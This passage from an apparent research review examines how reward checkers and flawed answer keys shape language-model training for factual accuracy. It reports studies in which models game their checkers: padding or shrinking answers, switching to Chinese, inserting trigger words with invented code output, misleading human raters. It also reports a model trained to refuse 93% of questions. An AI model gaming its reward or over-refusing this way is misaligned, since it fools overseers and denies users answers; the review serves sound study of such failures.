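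On SimpleQA, training changed the share of wrong answers much more than the share of correct ones. The untrained model declined to answer 81% of the questions and got 15% wrong. The FactGRPO model declined 41% and got 53% wrong, and the FAITH model never declined and got 95% wrong.

### Padded biographies and one-word answers

FactGRPO included at least one true but irrelevant claim in 36% of its biographies. For example, when asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, a version trained without the relevance term said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term, and the relevance term could have added at most 0.1 for a useful answer. Biographies with more irrelevant claims tended to earn higher rewards.

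The reward clearly permits padding, but it is less clear that it taught the model to pad. The 36% is the lowest figure among the methods that gave long answers, and the highest is 46%. Removing irrelevant claims from biographies lowered the untrained model's precision by 6.8 points and FactGRPO's by 4.1. But on Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO's precision fell most, by 15.3 points against 12.7 for the untrained model. FactGRPO's large loss on TruthfulQA also predates reinforcement learning, since the model scored 23.6% after the initial training on example answers.

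FAITH's one-word answers also come from that initial stage. The examples used there are short answers to quiz questions, and training on them cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. The average stayed at 3 during reinforcement learning. Amatya and colleagues count this as a failure because FAITH is presented as a general method for making models factual, although its original tests all used short questions.

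*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also seems to give the writer no reason to refuse. It samples six answers to each training question, treats the question as known if at least one answer is right, and records whether all six have the same meaning. The reward is 1 point for a correct answer plus a bonus between −2 and +2 that depends on these two facts. The bonus is set before the writer responds, so it is the same for a right answer, a wrong one and a refusal. Wrong answers and refusals therefore earn equal rewards under the published formula. In its original setup, the rebuilt model refused almost no questions, even though its own estimator classed 17% to 56% of them as unknown, depending on the dataset.

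### When refusing is the best answer

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) does reward refusals. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1, and a wrong answer −1. A writer with probability p of being right can expect 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points from answering. This exceeds the 1 point for refusing only when p is above two-thirds, the same threshold that the earlier abstention formula gives for a penalty of 2.

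KnowRL adds up to 1 point for the share of facts in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports. Amatya and colleagues describe this as partial credit for wrong answers only. If so, a wrong answer earns −0.5 when half the facts in its reasoning are supported, and the threshold falls to 60%.

Few answers to SimpleQA come near either threshold, because the questions are very hard for small models. In the original experiments with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training cut wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. Correct answers stayed at 1.7%, so the drop in wrong answers came entirely from refusing more often.

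In the reproduction, the released KnowRL model showed a more extreme version of this on 500 SimpleQA questions. Refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. The original measure of accuracy ignores refusals, so it rose from 2.0% (9 correct out of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (2 out of 35). Wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, which helps a user who would otherwise have believed them. But the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the model gained knowledge, and correct answers fell from nine to two.

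Training was also sensitive to its settings. The model ended up refusing at least 97% of the time when it was trained either with the released code's learning rate, which is ten times the paper's, or without the initial training on examples. With the paper's full training procedure, the refusal rate stayed near 0.2% during training.

### How much the reproduction can show

Amatya and colleagues also tested VeriScore's labels. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled for web support. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched their label 84% of the time, and they confirmed 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it flagged. VeriScore therefore probably makes the writers look less accurate than they are.

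The relevance labels had a similar bias. The reviewers confirmed 99% of the claims labelled relevant but only 55% of those labelled irrelevant, so the true share of padded biographies is probably below 36%. Both reviewers also judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims. For example, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported.

The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of method. When the researchers checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that gave long answers. The switch also moved FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

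The common comparison used much lighter training than the original projects. It trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model while the rest of the model stays fixed. FactGRPO had 400 training steps instead of about 3,700, and each method had only one run. The researchers also substituted their own components for some original ones that were unavailable. The results are therefore weak evidence against FactGRPO with full training, especially because Luo and colleagues found a clear gain from a VeriScore reward on a model of the same family and size. The evidence about what the rewards encourage is stronger, because much of it follows from the formulas.

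Amatya and colleagues wrote to the developers of all five methods about differences between the papers and the released materials. Only the FAITH team had replied when the study appeared. They supplied missing data for the part of the system that corrects answers with Wikipedia passages, and confirmed that they had lost one of its configuration files. The data arrived too late for the experiments, which left that part out. In the original results, most of the full system's gain of about ten points depended on that part.

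### A checker that says too little, and one that is too easy to please

The checker's own habits can also determine what a writer learns. In May 2026, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, compared four checkers while training a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical literature and answer patients' questions. Each checker labelled claims as supported, neutral or contradicted by the search results. The reward was:

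reward = answer score × (1 + checker score) + format penalty

The answer score measures similarity to a reference answer, with some credit for length. The checker score averages +1 for each supported claim, 0 for each neutral one and −1.5 for each contradicted one, weighted by the checker's confidence. If every claim is neutral, the checker score is 0 and the checker does not affect the reward.

This happened with a checker based on Meditron, a medical language model. It labelled at least 97% of claims neutral, although a version of the same model had reached 81% accuracy on a standard test. One cause was that the system cut the search results to a sentence or two before the checker read them. Allowing three times as much text raised the share of claims labelled supported from 0% to 35.7%. The checker also calculated its verdicts by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to each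 label, which favoured "neutral".

Even with this uninformative checker, training raised the answers' similarity to those written by physicians from 0.538 to 0.599, out of a maximum of 1. Ji and colleagues attribute the gain to the checking step, which made the model produce properly formatted answers. A writer can therefore improve during training with a checker even when it learns nothing from the checker's verdicts.

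A stronger checker, based on GPT-4o-mini, had instructions that discouraged neutral verdicts. The average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be contradicted. The researchers tried to fix this in stages:

| Change to the training | What the model did next |
|---|---|
| Penalty for answers under 50 characters or without the required tags | Answers grew to 216 characters, but 98% involved no search |
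| Bonus of 0.1 for searching | 97% involved a search, but answers shrank to 141 characters |
| Limits on searches and turns, set by the difficulty of the question | 64% of answers were in Chinese, which the English-language checker was less likely to contradict |
| Instruction to answer in English | The Chinese answers stopped |

After all four changes, the answers had a similarity score of 0.601. Using a small classifier trained on clinical text as the checker gave a score of 0.600 without those changes. The classifier labelled 54% of claims as supported, versus 86% for the unrepaired GPT-4o-mini checker, and the answers of the model trained with it did not shrink during training. Ji and colleagues recommend this kind of checker. They also advise developers to examine the mix of verdicts a checker gives on the writer's own answers, because accuracy on a standard test did not predict either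 failure.

They also suggest that a checker that supports a moderate share of claims is safer than one that supports most of them, but the evidence is weak. Each setup had only one training run, and the difference in answer quality between the classifier and the unrepaired GPT-4o-mini checker (0.600 against 0.591) could be noise. The same classifier labelled 85% of claims as supported when it was used to train a smaller model, yet that model did not develop the shortcuts.

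## How a checker's mistakes affect the model trained on its verdicts

A checker that makes mistakes sometimes rewards a writer for false claims and penalises it for true ones. Random mistakes mostly slow the writer's learning. Mistakes that depend on something the writer controls, such as a particular word, can do much more harm, because the writer can learn to cause them. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can work out which verdicts were wrong.

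### How random mistakes shrink the reward

Suppose each of a writer's answers is a single claim, which earns 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if the checker flags it. The checker in the running example flags 4% of true claims, so a true claim earns 0.96 on average. It accepts 20% of false claims, so a false claim earns 0.20. The gap between the two is J:

(1 − false-alarm rate) − miss rate = 0.96 − 0.20 = 0.76

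With a perfect checker, the gap is 1. GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, so the 0.20 reward that even false claims receive cancels out, and only the gap affects what the writer learns.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantages of true and false claims then differ by J divided by that standard deviation. If half of the writer's claims are false, the difference is 77% of what it would be with a perfect checker. If only 5% are false, it is 62%, because true claims then receive 38 of the 78 zero rewards.

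### Above, at and below zero

Rad and colleagues derive how p, the share of a writer's answers that are wrong, changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer:

speed of change in p = −(learning rate) × (J ÷ standard deviation) × p² × (1 − p)²

If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, the rewards don't push the writer in either direction, and if J is negative, wrong answers become more common until they replace the correct ones. On this account, random mistakes change how fast the writer learns but not what it eventually learns. At a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. The speed is also zero when p is 1, so a writer that never answers a question correctly can't learn to do so from rewards alone.

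To test the effect of a checker's mistakes, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changed some of the verdicts. They ran each setting five times. The model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training.

| J | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
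| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the prediction, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one. In theory, they would not catch up under the common penalty for moving away from the original model, because the share of wrong answers settles at a level that depends on J.

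At a J of 0.3, misses harm training more than false alarms do, and Rad and colleagues conclude that misses are especially dangerous. Their formula suggests that the comparison depends on the writer's accuracy. For a writer that is right 12.8% of the time, J divided by the standard deviation is about 1.6 if all the mistakes are false alarms and 0.7 if all are misses. For a writer that is right 95% of the time, it is about 0.7 for false alarms and 2.5 for misses, so false alarms should slow learning more. With groups of eight attempts, both differences are smaller but in the same direction.

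### Random and systematic mistakes

A mistake is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if its probability also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as wording or format. The derivation of J as a scaling factor assumes random mistakes, but real checkers make many systematic ones.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct mathematics answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four rule-based checkers. The checkers' acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Spaces or punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, were involved in 93% of one checker's failures. Another checker allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the correct number was smaller.

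Unlike rule-based checkers, those based on language models tend to approve wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on one mathematics test in which a rule-based checker had a false-alarm rate of 10.4% and no misses, while a language model had a miss rate of 33.6% and a false-alarm rate of 16.2%. Researchers have also found that language-model checkers sometimes approve empty or stock answers.

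A writer can raise its reward by padding or trimming its answers, even when every verdict is right. If the checker consistently accepts wrong answers that have a certain feature, the writer can also raise its reward by producing that feature.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured how a checker's mistakes affect training. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could add one kind of mistake at a time to the verdicts and still track each model's true accuracy. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions with four attempts at each.

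They added random misses or false alarms at rates of 20% and 50%, and also tested several systematic mistakes. One altered checker rejected right answers that used a common marker for displayed equations, and another rejected right answers written in English. Others accepted wrong answers close to the correct number, or any answer that contained a chosen word. The table shows the share of 500 new questions that the models answered correctly after training.

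| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| Always right | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Random false alarms, 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Random misses, 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with the equation marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
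| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a *delay*, the model learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate as it would with correct verdicts, although OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps with 50% false alarms. In a *plateau*, accuracy rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a *collapse*, accuracy falls, in this case almost to zero. The two rows with random mistakes both have a J of 0.5. False alarms harmed OLMo's training more than misses did, while the reverse was true for Qwen, which is another reason to doubt that either kind of mistake is generally worse.

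The plateau for nearly correct answers occurred because, by about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave. Nearly all attempts then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from. A fact-checker that accepted dates a year or two off might have a similar effect, though nobody has tested this.

The two words had different effects because of what the models wrote with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it before reasoning that was mostly correct, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output.

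The pattern was the same in repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but it changed in a model already trained to follow instructions. That model never wrote "python", so the loophole had no effect. However, accepting nearly correct answers usually made the model collapse instead of levelling off.

### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

To find out which loopholes are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase that guaranteed acceptance. For each phrase they measured how often it appeared before training and its *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would get from a perfect checker. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the others in their groups. These four phrases illustrate the results:

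| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases were about equally common, so they created loopholes of similar size, but one caused a collapse and the other a plateau. With "reason step by", the model learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was rare enough that the model learned to answer correctly without it.

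In another test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those above the correct number or only those below it. This lowered the initial miss rate but made the result worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

A very high initial error rate can also do little lasting harm. The checker that rejected right answers in English began with a false-alarm rate of nearly 100%, but this only delayed learning. Qwen avoided the false alarms by switching to Chinese, as the medical writer in the previous section did, and OLMo avoided them by adding repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A model can learn to avoid a false alarm if it has another way to give the right answer. If the checker rejected every answer on some topic, the model would learn nothing about it.

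Using a perfect checker in one step out of ten was mostly enough for performance to improve late instead of plateauing, but preventing the collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger, but combined it with correct reasoning.

Rad and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover mistakes that a model can learn to cause. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) develops a theory of reward hacking for such cases and tests it on a language model, with occasional audits that supply correct labels.

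### When people are the checkers

Human checkers can also make mistakes that a model learns to exploit. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with rewards meant to reflect human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The models became more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long stories and by 18.3% on programming tasks.

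Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and disputed the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. When they gave the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained, and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

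Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three training setups and didn't repeat the study with people. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone may not explain the original result. They still consider the underlying risk plausible. The original experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval misleads people, but it illustrates what can happen when a checker judges claims without the relevant evidence.

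### Is an imperfect checker good enough?

Some studies conclude that training tolerates many mistakes, and others that mistakes are destructive. In the first group, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems. With a given probability, it reversed the test results for every attempt at a problem. At reversal rates of up to 20%, the model scored within one point of what it scored when trained on correct results, and at 30% it scored about two points lower. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval at the 20% rate that runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

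Reversing a whole group of verdicts is a mild mistake because it only changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens 20% of the time, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60% of its normal size. Reversing the results of individual attempts scrambles the ranking within the group and appears to do more damage. At a rate of 10%, the best score was about 0.86 with individual reversals and 0.89 with group reversals, compared with 0.90 without mistakes.

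The study also tried unequal rates of misses and false alarms, but its design can't show which kind of mistake is worse. One random decision determined whether to reverse the verdicts on all the right answers in a group, and another did the same for all the wrong answers. If only one set was reversed, every attempt in the group got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from that group. This was true for both kinds of mistake.

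Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach the opposite conclusion. They found that a set of training labels that earlier work treated as all wrong included some correct ones. After they removed the correct labels, models trained on the wrong ones did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on correct labels. Real annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12% on the task of turning questions into database queries.

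Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference between the two results to the kind of mistake in each study. Plesner and colleagues chose at random which verdicts to reverse each time a problem came up, so the mistakes tended to average out. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels stayed the same throughout training, and they were wrong answers that the model itself had given. On a question with such a label, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts a wrong one that the model is likely to repeat. J is therefore negative for that question, even if its average across all questions is well above zero.

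Differences in training explain some of the other conflicts. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random reversals lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That training had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the theory also predicts lower final accuracy under those conditions.

Two findings still don't fit the theory. When Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 30% of questions, a Llama model collapsed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. A Qwen model trained with 40% of verdicts reversed still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct verdicts. In another experiment, completely random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on the same test by 21.4 points, although J was zero and the theory predicts no improvement. The gain was largely absent in other model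 families, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions.

Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, provide some evidence from medicine, law and finance. They trained models with different checkers that judged answers against lists of criteria, and measured how well each checker agreed with three stronger models. Agreement poorly predicted which checker would train the best model. On the harder medical questions, two checkers had the same F1 of about 0.76. One produced some of the best results, while the other, an 8-billion-parameter model checking answers from a copy of itself, made the trained model worse. Stronger language models supplied both the reference labels and the final scores, so any mistakes they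 share with the checkers would go unnoticed.

### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows a checker's error rates, simple formulas can undo the average effect of random mistakes. Cai and colleagues describe two. *Backward correction* replaces the reward with an estimate of what a perfect checker would have given:

corrected reward = (reward − miss rate) ÷ J

In the running example, an accepted claim earns (1 − 0.20) ÷ 0.76, or about 1.05, and a flagged claim earns about −0.26. True claims then earn an average of 1, and false claims an average of 0. The correction requires both error rates, and it makes the reward noisier when J is small. At a J of 0.1, it multiplies every difference in reward by ten.

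*Forward correction* requires only the false-alarm rate. It gives an accepted answer a weight equal to that rate (0.04 in the example) and a flagged answer a weight of the rate minus 1 (−0.96). True claims then have an average weight of 0 and false claims −0.76. On average, training pushes the writer away from false claims and leaves true ones alone, which moves it in the same direction as a perfect checker would. Both corrections have to replace GRPO's usual advantages, because GRPO's advantage calculation would cancel them if they were applied before it.

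Cai and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model for a second opinion. With a real rule-based checker, forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points, depending on the model being trained. Accepting the answers that the second model approved helped less, and for three of the four trained models it did worse than the rule-based checker alone.

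Correction helped much more in a test with artificial mistakes, in which the false-alarm rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Accuracy fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without correction, but rose to 31.2% with backward correction and 31.9% with forward correction. Here too, J alone doesn't predict the uncorrected result, since J was at least 0.35 for every format.

Forward correction also tolerated poor estimates of the false-alarm rate, while backward correction did worse when the estimated error rates were too high. But both methods assume that a checker's mistakes are roughly random. According to Gupta and Joshi, forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels even with the true error rates, and nobody has tested either method on misses that a writer can learn to cause. There is little reason to expect either method to work on such misses, because the formulas treat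 all accepted answers alike and can't separate a right answer from a wrong one that contains the trigger.

### Error rates change as the writer improves

A checker's error rates depend on the claims it checks, and training the writer changes those claims. Suppose the checker in the running example always misses the same kinds of error. Training discourages the 40 false claims that it flags but not the 10 that it accepts. If the writer stops making 36 of the 40, it makes only 14 false claims, and the checker misses 10 of them. The writer has improved a great deal, but the checker's miss rate has risen from 20% to 71% and its J has fallen from 0.76 to about 0.25.

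A stronger writer's remaining mistakes may also be harder to recognise. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that worked without reference answers. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models it checked became stronger, though these were different models, not one model during training. It also wrongly rejected 49% of right answers on hard problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. In a medical training run with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had wrongly approved grew from 39% to 65%. But false alarms, where the checker rejects right answers, can become rarer if the writer learns which formats the checker accepts.

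For these reasons, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker on the writer's own answers both before and after training. Their survey proposes that studies report the following:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Its name, version and settings, including how it extracts answers, and which separate system graded the final results |
| Mistakes | Miss and false-alarm rates, or J with a margin of error, at the start and end of training; whether the mistakes are random or systematic; the results of deliberate attempts to fool a model-based checker |
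| Training | A trusted measure of accuracy alongside the reward; the final result as well as the best one; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one family of models; a comparison with random rewards; tests newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without an answer key | How often the reward itself is right, judged against correct answers |
| Data | Checks of the answer key, and the checker's individual verdicts |

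Training needs a trusted measure of accuracy alongside the reward, because the reward can rise while accuracy falls. In one run, Plesner and colleagues replaced the programming tests with a 4-billion-parameter model that predicted whether the code would pass. The scores it gave the writer kept rising, but the writer's true score peaked at 0.70 early in training and then fell to 0.65. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score reached 0.87.

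## Testing a checker against labels that contain mistakes

Measuring a checker's error rates requires an answer key, and the people or models that write the key make mistakes. If the key is wrong about a claim and the checker is right, the test counts an error against the checker, which can make it look worse than it is. When both are wrong in the same way, the test counts the verdict as correct, so the checker can look better than it is.

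### How a perfect checker appears to miss 17% of errors

Suppose the labellers of the 1,000 claims in the running example missed 10% of the 50 false claims and marked 1% of the 950 true ones as false. Their labels then mark 54.5 claims as false on average, of which 45 are false and 9.5 are true. A perfect checker flags the 45 false claims and accepts the 9.5 true ones, so it appears to miss 9.5 out of 54.5 errors, or 17%. It also flags the five false claims that were labelled true, and these look like false alarms.

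The whole 17% comes from the key's 1% error rate on true claims, which has a large effect because there are 19 true claims for every false one. If half of the 1,000 claims were false, the same key would give the perfect checker an apparent miss rate of only 1.1%, but an apparent false-alarm rate of 9.2%.

For an imperfect checker, let w be the share of the key's "false" labels that are right, and v the share of its "true" labels that are right. In the example, w is 83% and v is 99.5%. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the key's, then:

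apparent miss rate = w × miss rate + (1 − w) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

apparent false-alarm rate = v × false-alarm rate + (1 − v) × (1 − miss rate)

The second term in the first line covers true claims that the key calls false. The checker rightly accepts most of them, and the test records each acceptance as a miss. Subtracting both lines from 1 gives a simpler result:

apparent *J* = *J* × (w + v − 1)

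The factor here is 0.82, and it depends only on the key and the base rate. Independent label mistakes therefore lower every checker's *J* by the same proportion and don't change the checkers' ranking, except by chance.

### When the checker and the key share mistakes

Now suppose the working checker, which really misses 20% of false claims and flags 4% of true ones, makes every mistake in the key and some others.

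| Checker | Real *J* | Apparent miss rate | Apparent false-alarm rate | Apparent *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 17% | 0.5% | 0.82 |
| Working, independent mistakes | 0.76 | 33% | 4.4% | 0.62 |
| Working, shares all the key's mistakes | 0.76 | 9% | 3.0% | 0.88 |

When the working checker shares the labels' mistakes, it outscores the perfect one. The same problem occurs in medical testing. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the example of a test that detects 80% of infections but appears to detect 96% if its mistakes on infected patients have a correlation of 0.4 with those of the reference test. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that even a classifier with no skill can get a fairly high score this way. If the labels were wrong on 30% of cases, and a coin toss was wrong on all of those cases,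 the two would agree on 80% of cases overall.

A labeller's slips, such as a misread sentence or a wrong click, are probably close to independent of a checker's mistakes. Shared mistakes are more likely when the labeller and the checker rely on the same misleading web page, or when related models write both the labels and the verdicts. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. The researchers also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the grader's company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

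Labels from another company's model may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across the six leading models in the study, pairs from different companies shared errors about as much as pairs from the same company.

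Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate judges all appear wrong wherever the key is wrong. Three judges that each make independent errors 5% of the time, graded against a key with 4% wrong labels, would each appear 91% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.40. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation barely changed, but they tested weaker models, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect.

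*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. Possible explanations include habits that the automated judges share, unstated conventions among the human raters, and disagreement between those raters. The data were not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Finding bad labels with models

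A label is worth rechecking when several capable models disagree with it. Seo and colleagues did this for the 1,749 examples left after filtering and balancing 14 fact-checking datasets. Four models judged each example, and at least one disagreed with the human label in 40% of cases. Three other models then checked the reasoning behind these verdicts for completeness, coherence and soundness. If all three approved, the example went to two of the researchers, who spent about four minutes on each.

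This left 344 examples for people to read, a fifth of the total. In 117 the original label was wrong, in 159 the right label was debatable, and in 68 the model was wrong. The first two groups make up about 16% of all the examples. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original datasets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the data and didn't inspect every example.

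The researchers corrected the wrong labels, set the ambiguous examples aside, and compared nine checkers' scores before and after these changes. The table shows macro-F1 for the five highest-ranked checkers.

| Checker | Original labels | Rank | Cleaned labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
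| OpenAI's o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

The models are old, but a difference of one to three points between checkers is still weak evidence for ranking one above the other if 16% of the labels are wrong or debatable.

It is harder to say how much of MiniCheck's fall reflects its real quality. Seo and colleagues changed or removed a label only if at least one of the four models disagreed with it, so a wrong label stayed if all four made the same mistake as the key. They left the four models out of the ranking to avoid favouring them, but o1 comes from the same company as two of the four, and related models tend to share mistakes. Their preliminary checks suggested that few wrong labels remained among the examples they didn't inspect.

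The ambiguous examples have a similar selection problem. MiniCheck scored 30.9 on them and o1 only 9.4. Seo and colleagues attribute this gap to differences in how the original datasets labelled unclear cases. But an ambiguous example could enter this set only if a large model had disagreed with its label, so other large models were likely to score badly too.

### What cleaning can hide

The danger is greatest when a developer cleans the key with the same checker they will test against it. The table shows the results of two cleaning methods on the running example, in which the checker's real miss rate is 20%.

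| Treatment of the key | Apparent miss rate, independent mistakes | Apparent miss rate, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 33% | 9% |
| Experts settle every disagreement between checker and key | 18% | 9% |
| Developer deletes every claim on which they disagree | 0% | 0% |

Deleting every claim on which the checker and the key disagree would give any checker a perfect score, because only disagreements count as errors. Expert review of the disagreements works well if the checker's mistakes are independent of the key's. The experts read about 60 claims and correct nearly all the bad labels. But if the checker shares all the key's mistakes, the experts never see a bad label, and the checker's score stays too high.

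A developer can detect this by having experts also label a random sample of claims on which the checker and the key agree. In the example with shared mistakes, about 1.5% of those claims have wrong labels, so a sample of 200 would contain about three.

Models can still be good at finding label errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), experts compared crowd workers' ratings of summaries with models' ratings wherever the two differed. They found the models' ratings closer to the truth at every level of model confidence, and more often when confidence was high. This is good evidence for reviewing disagreements, but the comparison can't detect mistakes that models and crowd workers share.

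### Claims without a settled verdict

Experts cannot settle some disagreements because the examples are ambiguous. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a document refers to "United" and the claim to the "Red Devils", a nickname of the football club Manchester United. A reader who knows the nickname can accept the claim, while one who relies only on the document may not. The most common source of ambiguity was missing or indirect context (38%), followed by vague or ambiguous wording (30%), background knowledge (20%) and rounding (10%).

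Small changes in instructions can decide the verdict on ambiguous claims. o1 accepted 87% of claims with missing or indirect context when its prompt had no examples, and 60% when it had nine worked examples. Neither figure is an error rate, because the share it should have accepted is unknown. Besides a checker's miss and false-alarm rates, a developer can separately report the share of ambiguous claims it flags. Dropping these claims would make the test easier than real use, where people still ask about them.

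Another option is to keep the human reviewers' votes instead of reducing them to a majority label. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) treats the true label as uncertain and bases its probability on the votes, after adding half a vote to each side. If three of four reviewers call a claim false, it counts as false with an average probability of 3.5 ÷ 5, or 70%. If all four do, the figure is 90%. Accepting the first claim then lowers a checker's score less than accepting the second. This method suits claims that have a right answer but are hard for reviewers to judge. For the "Red Devils" claim, 70% would measure how many reviewers read it one way, and more votes wouldn't settle which reading is right.

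### Correcting for known mistakes in the key

If a developer knows how often the key is wrong, an old formula from medical testing can recover the checker's real recall. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, attribute it to Staquet and colleagues. In the terms used here, with *a* for the key's false-alarm rate:

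recall = (flags × (1 − *a*) − flags on claims the key calls true) ÷ (claims the key calls false − all claims × *a*)

When the mistakes are independent, the working checker raises 78 flags, about 41.6 of them on claims labeled true in the key. The formula gives (77.2 − 41.6) ÷ (54.5 − 10), or 80%, which is the real recall. The uncorrected figure was 67%.

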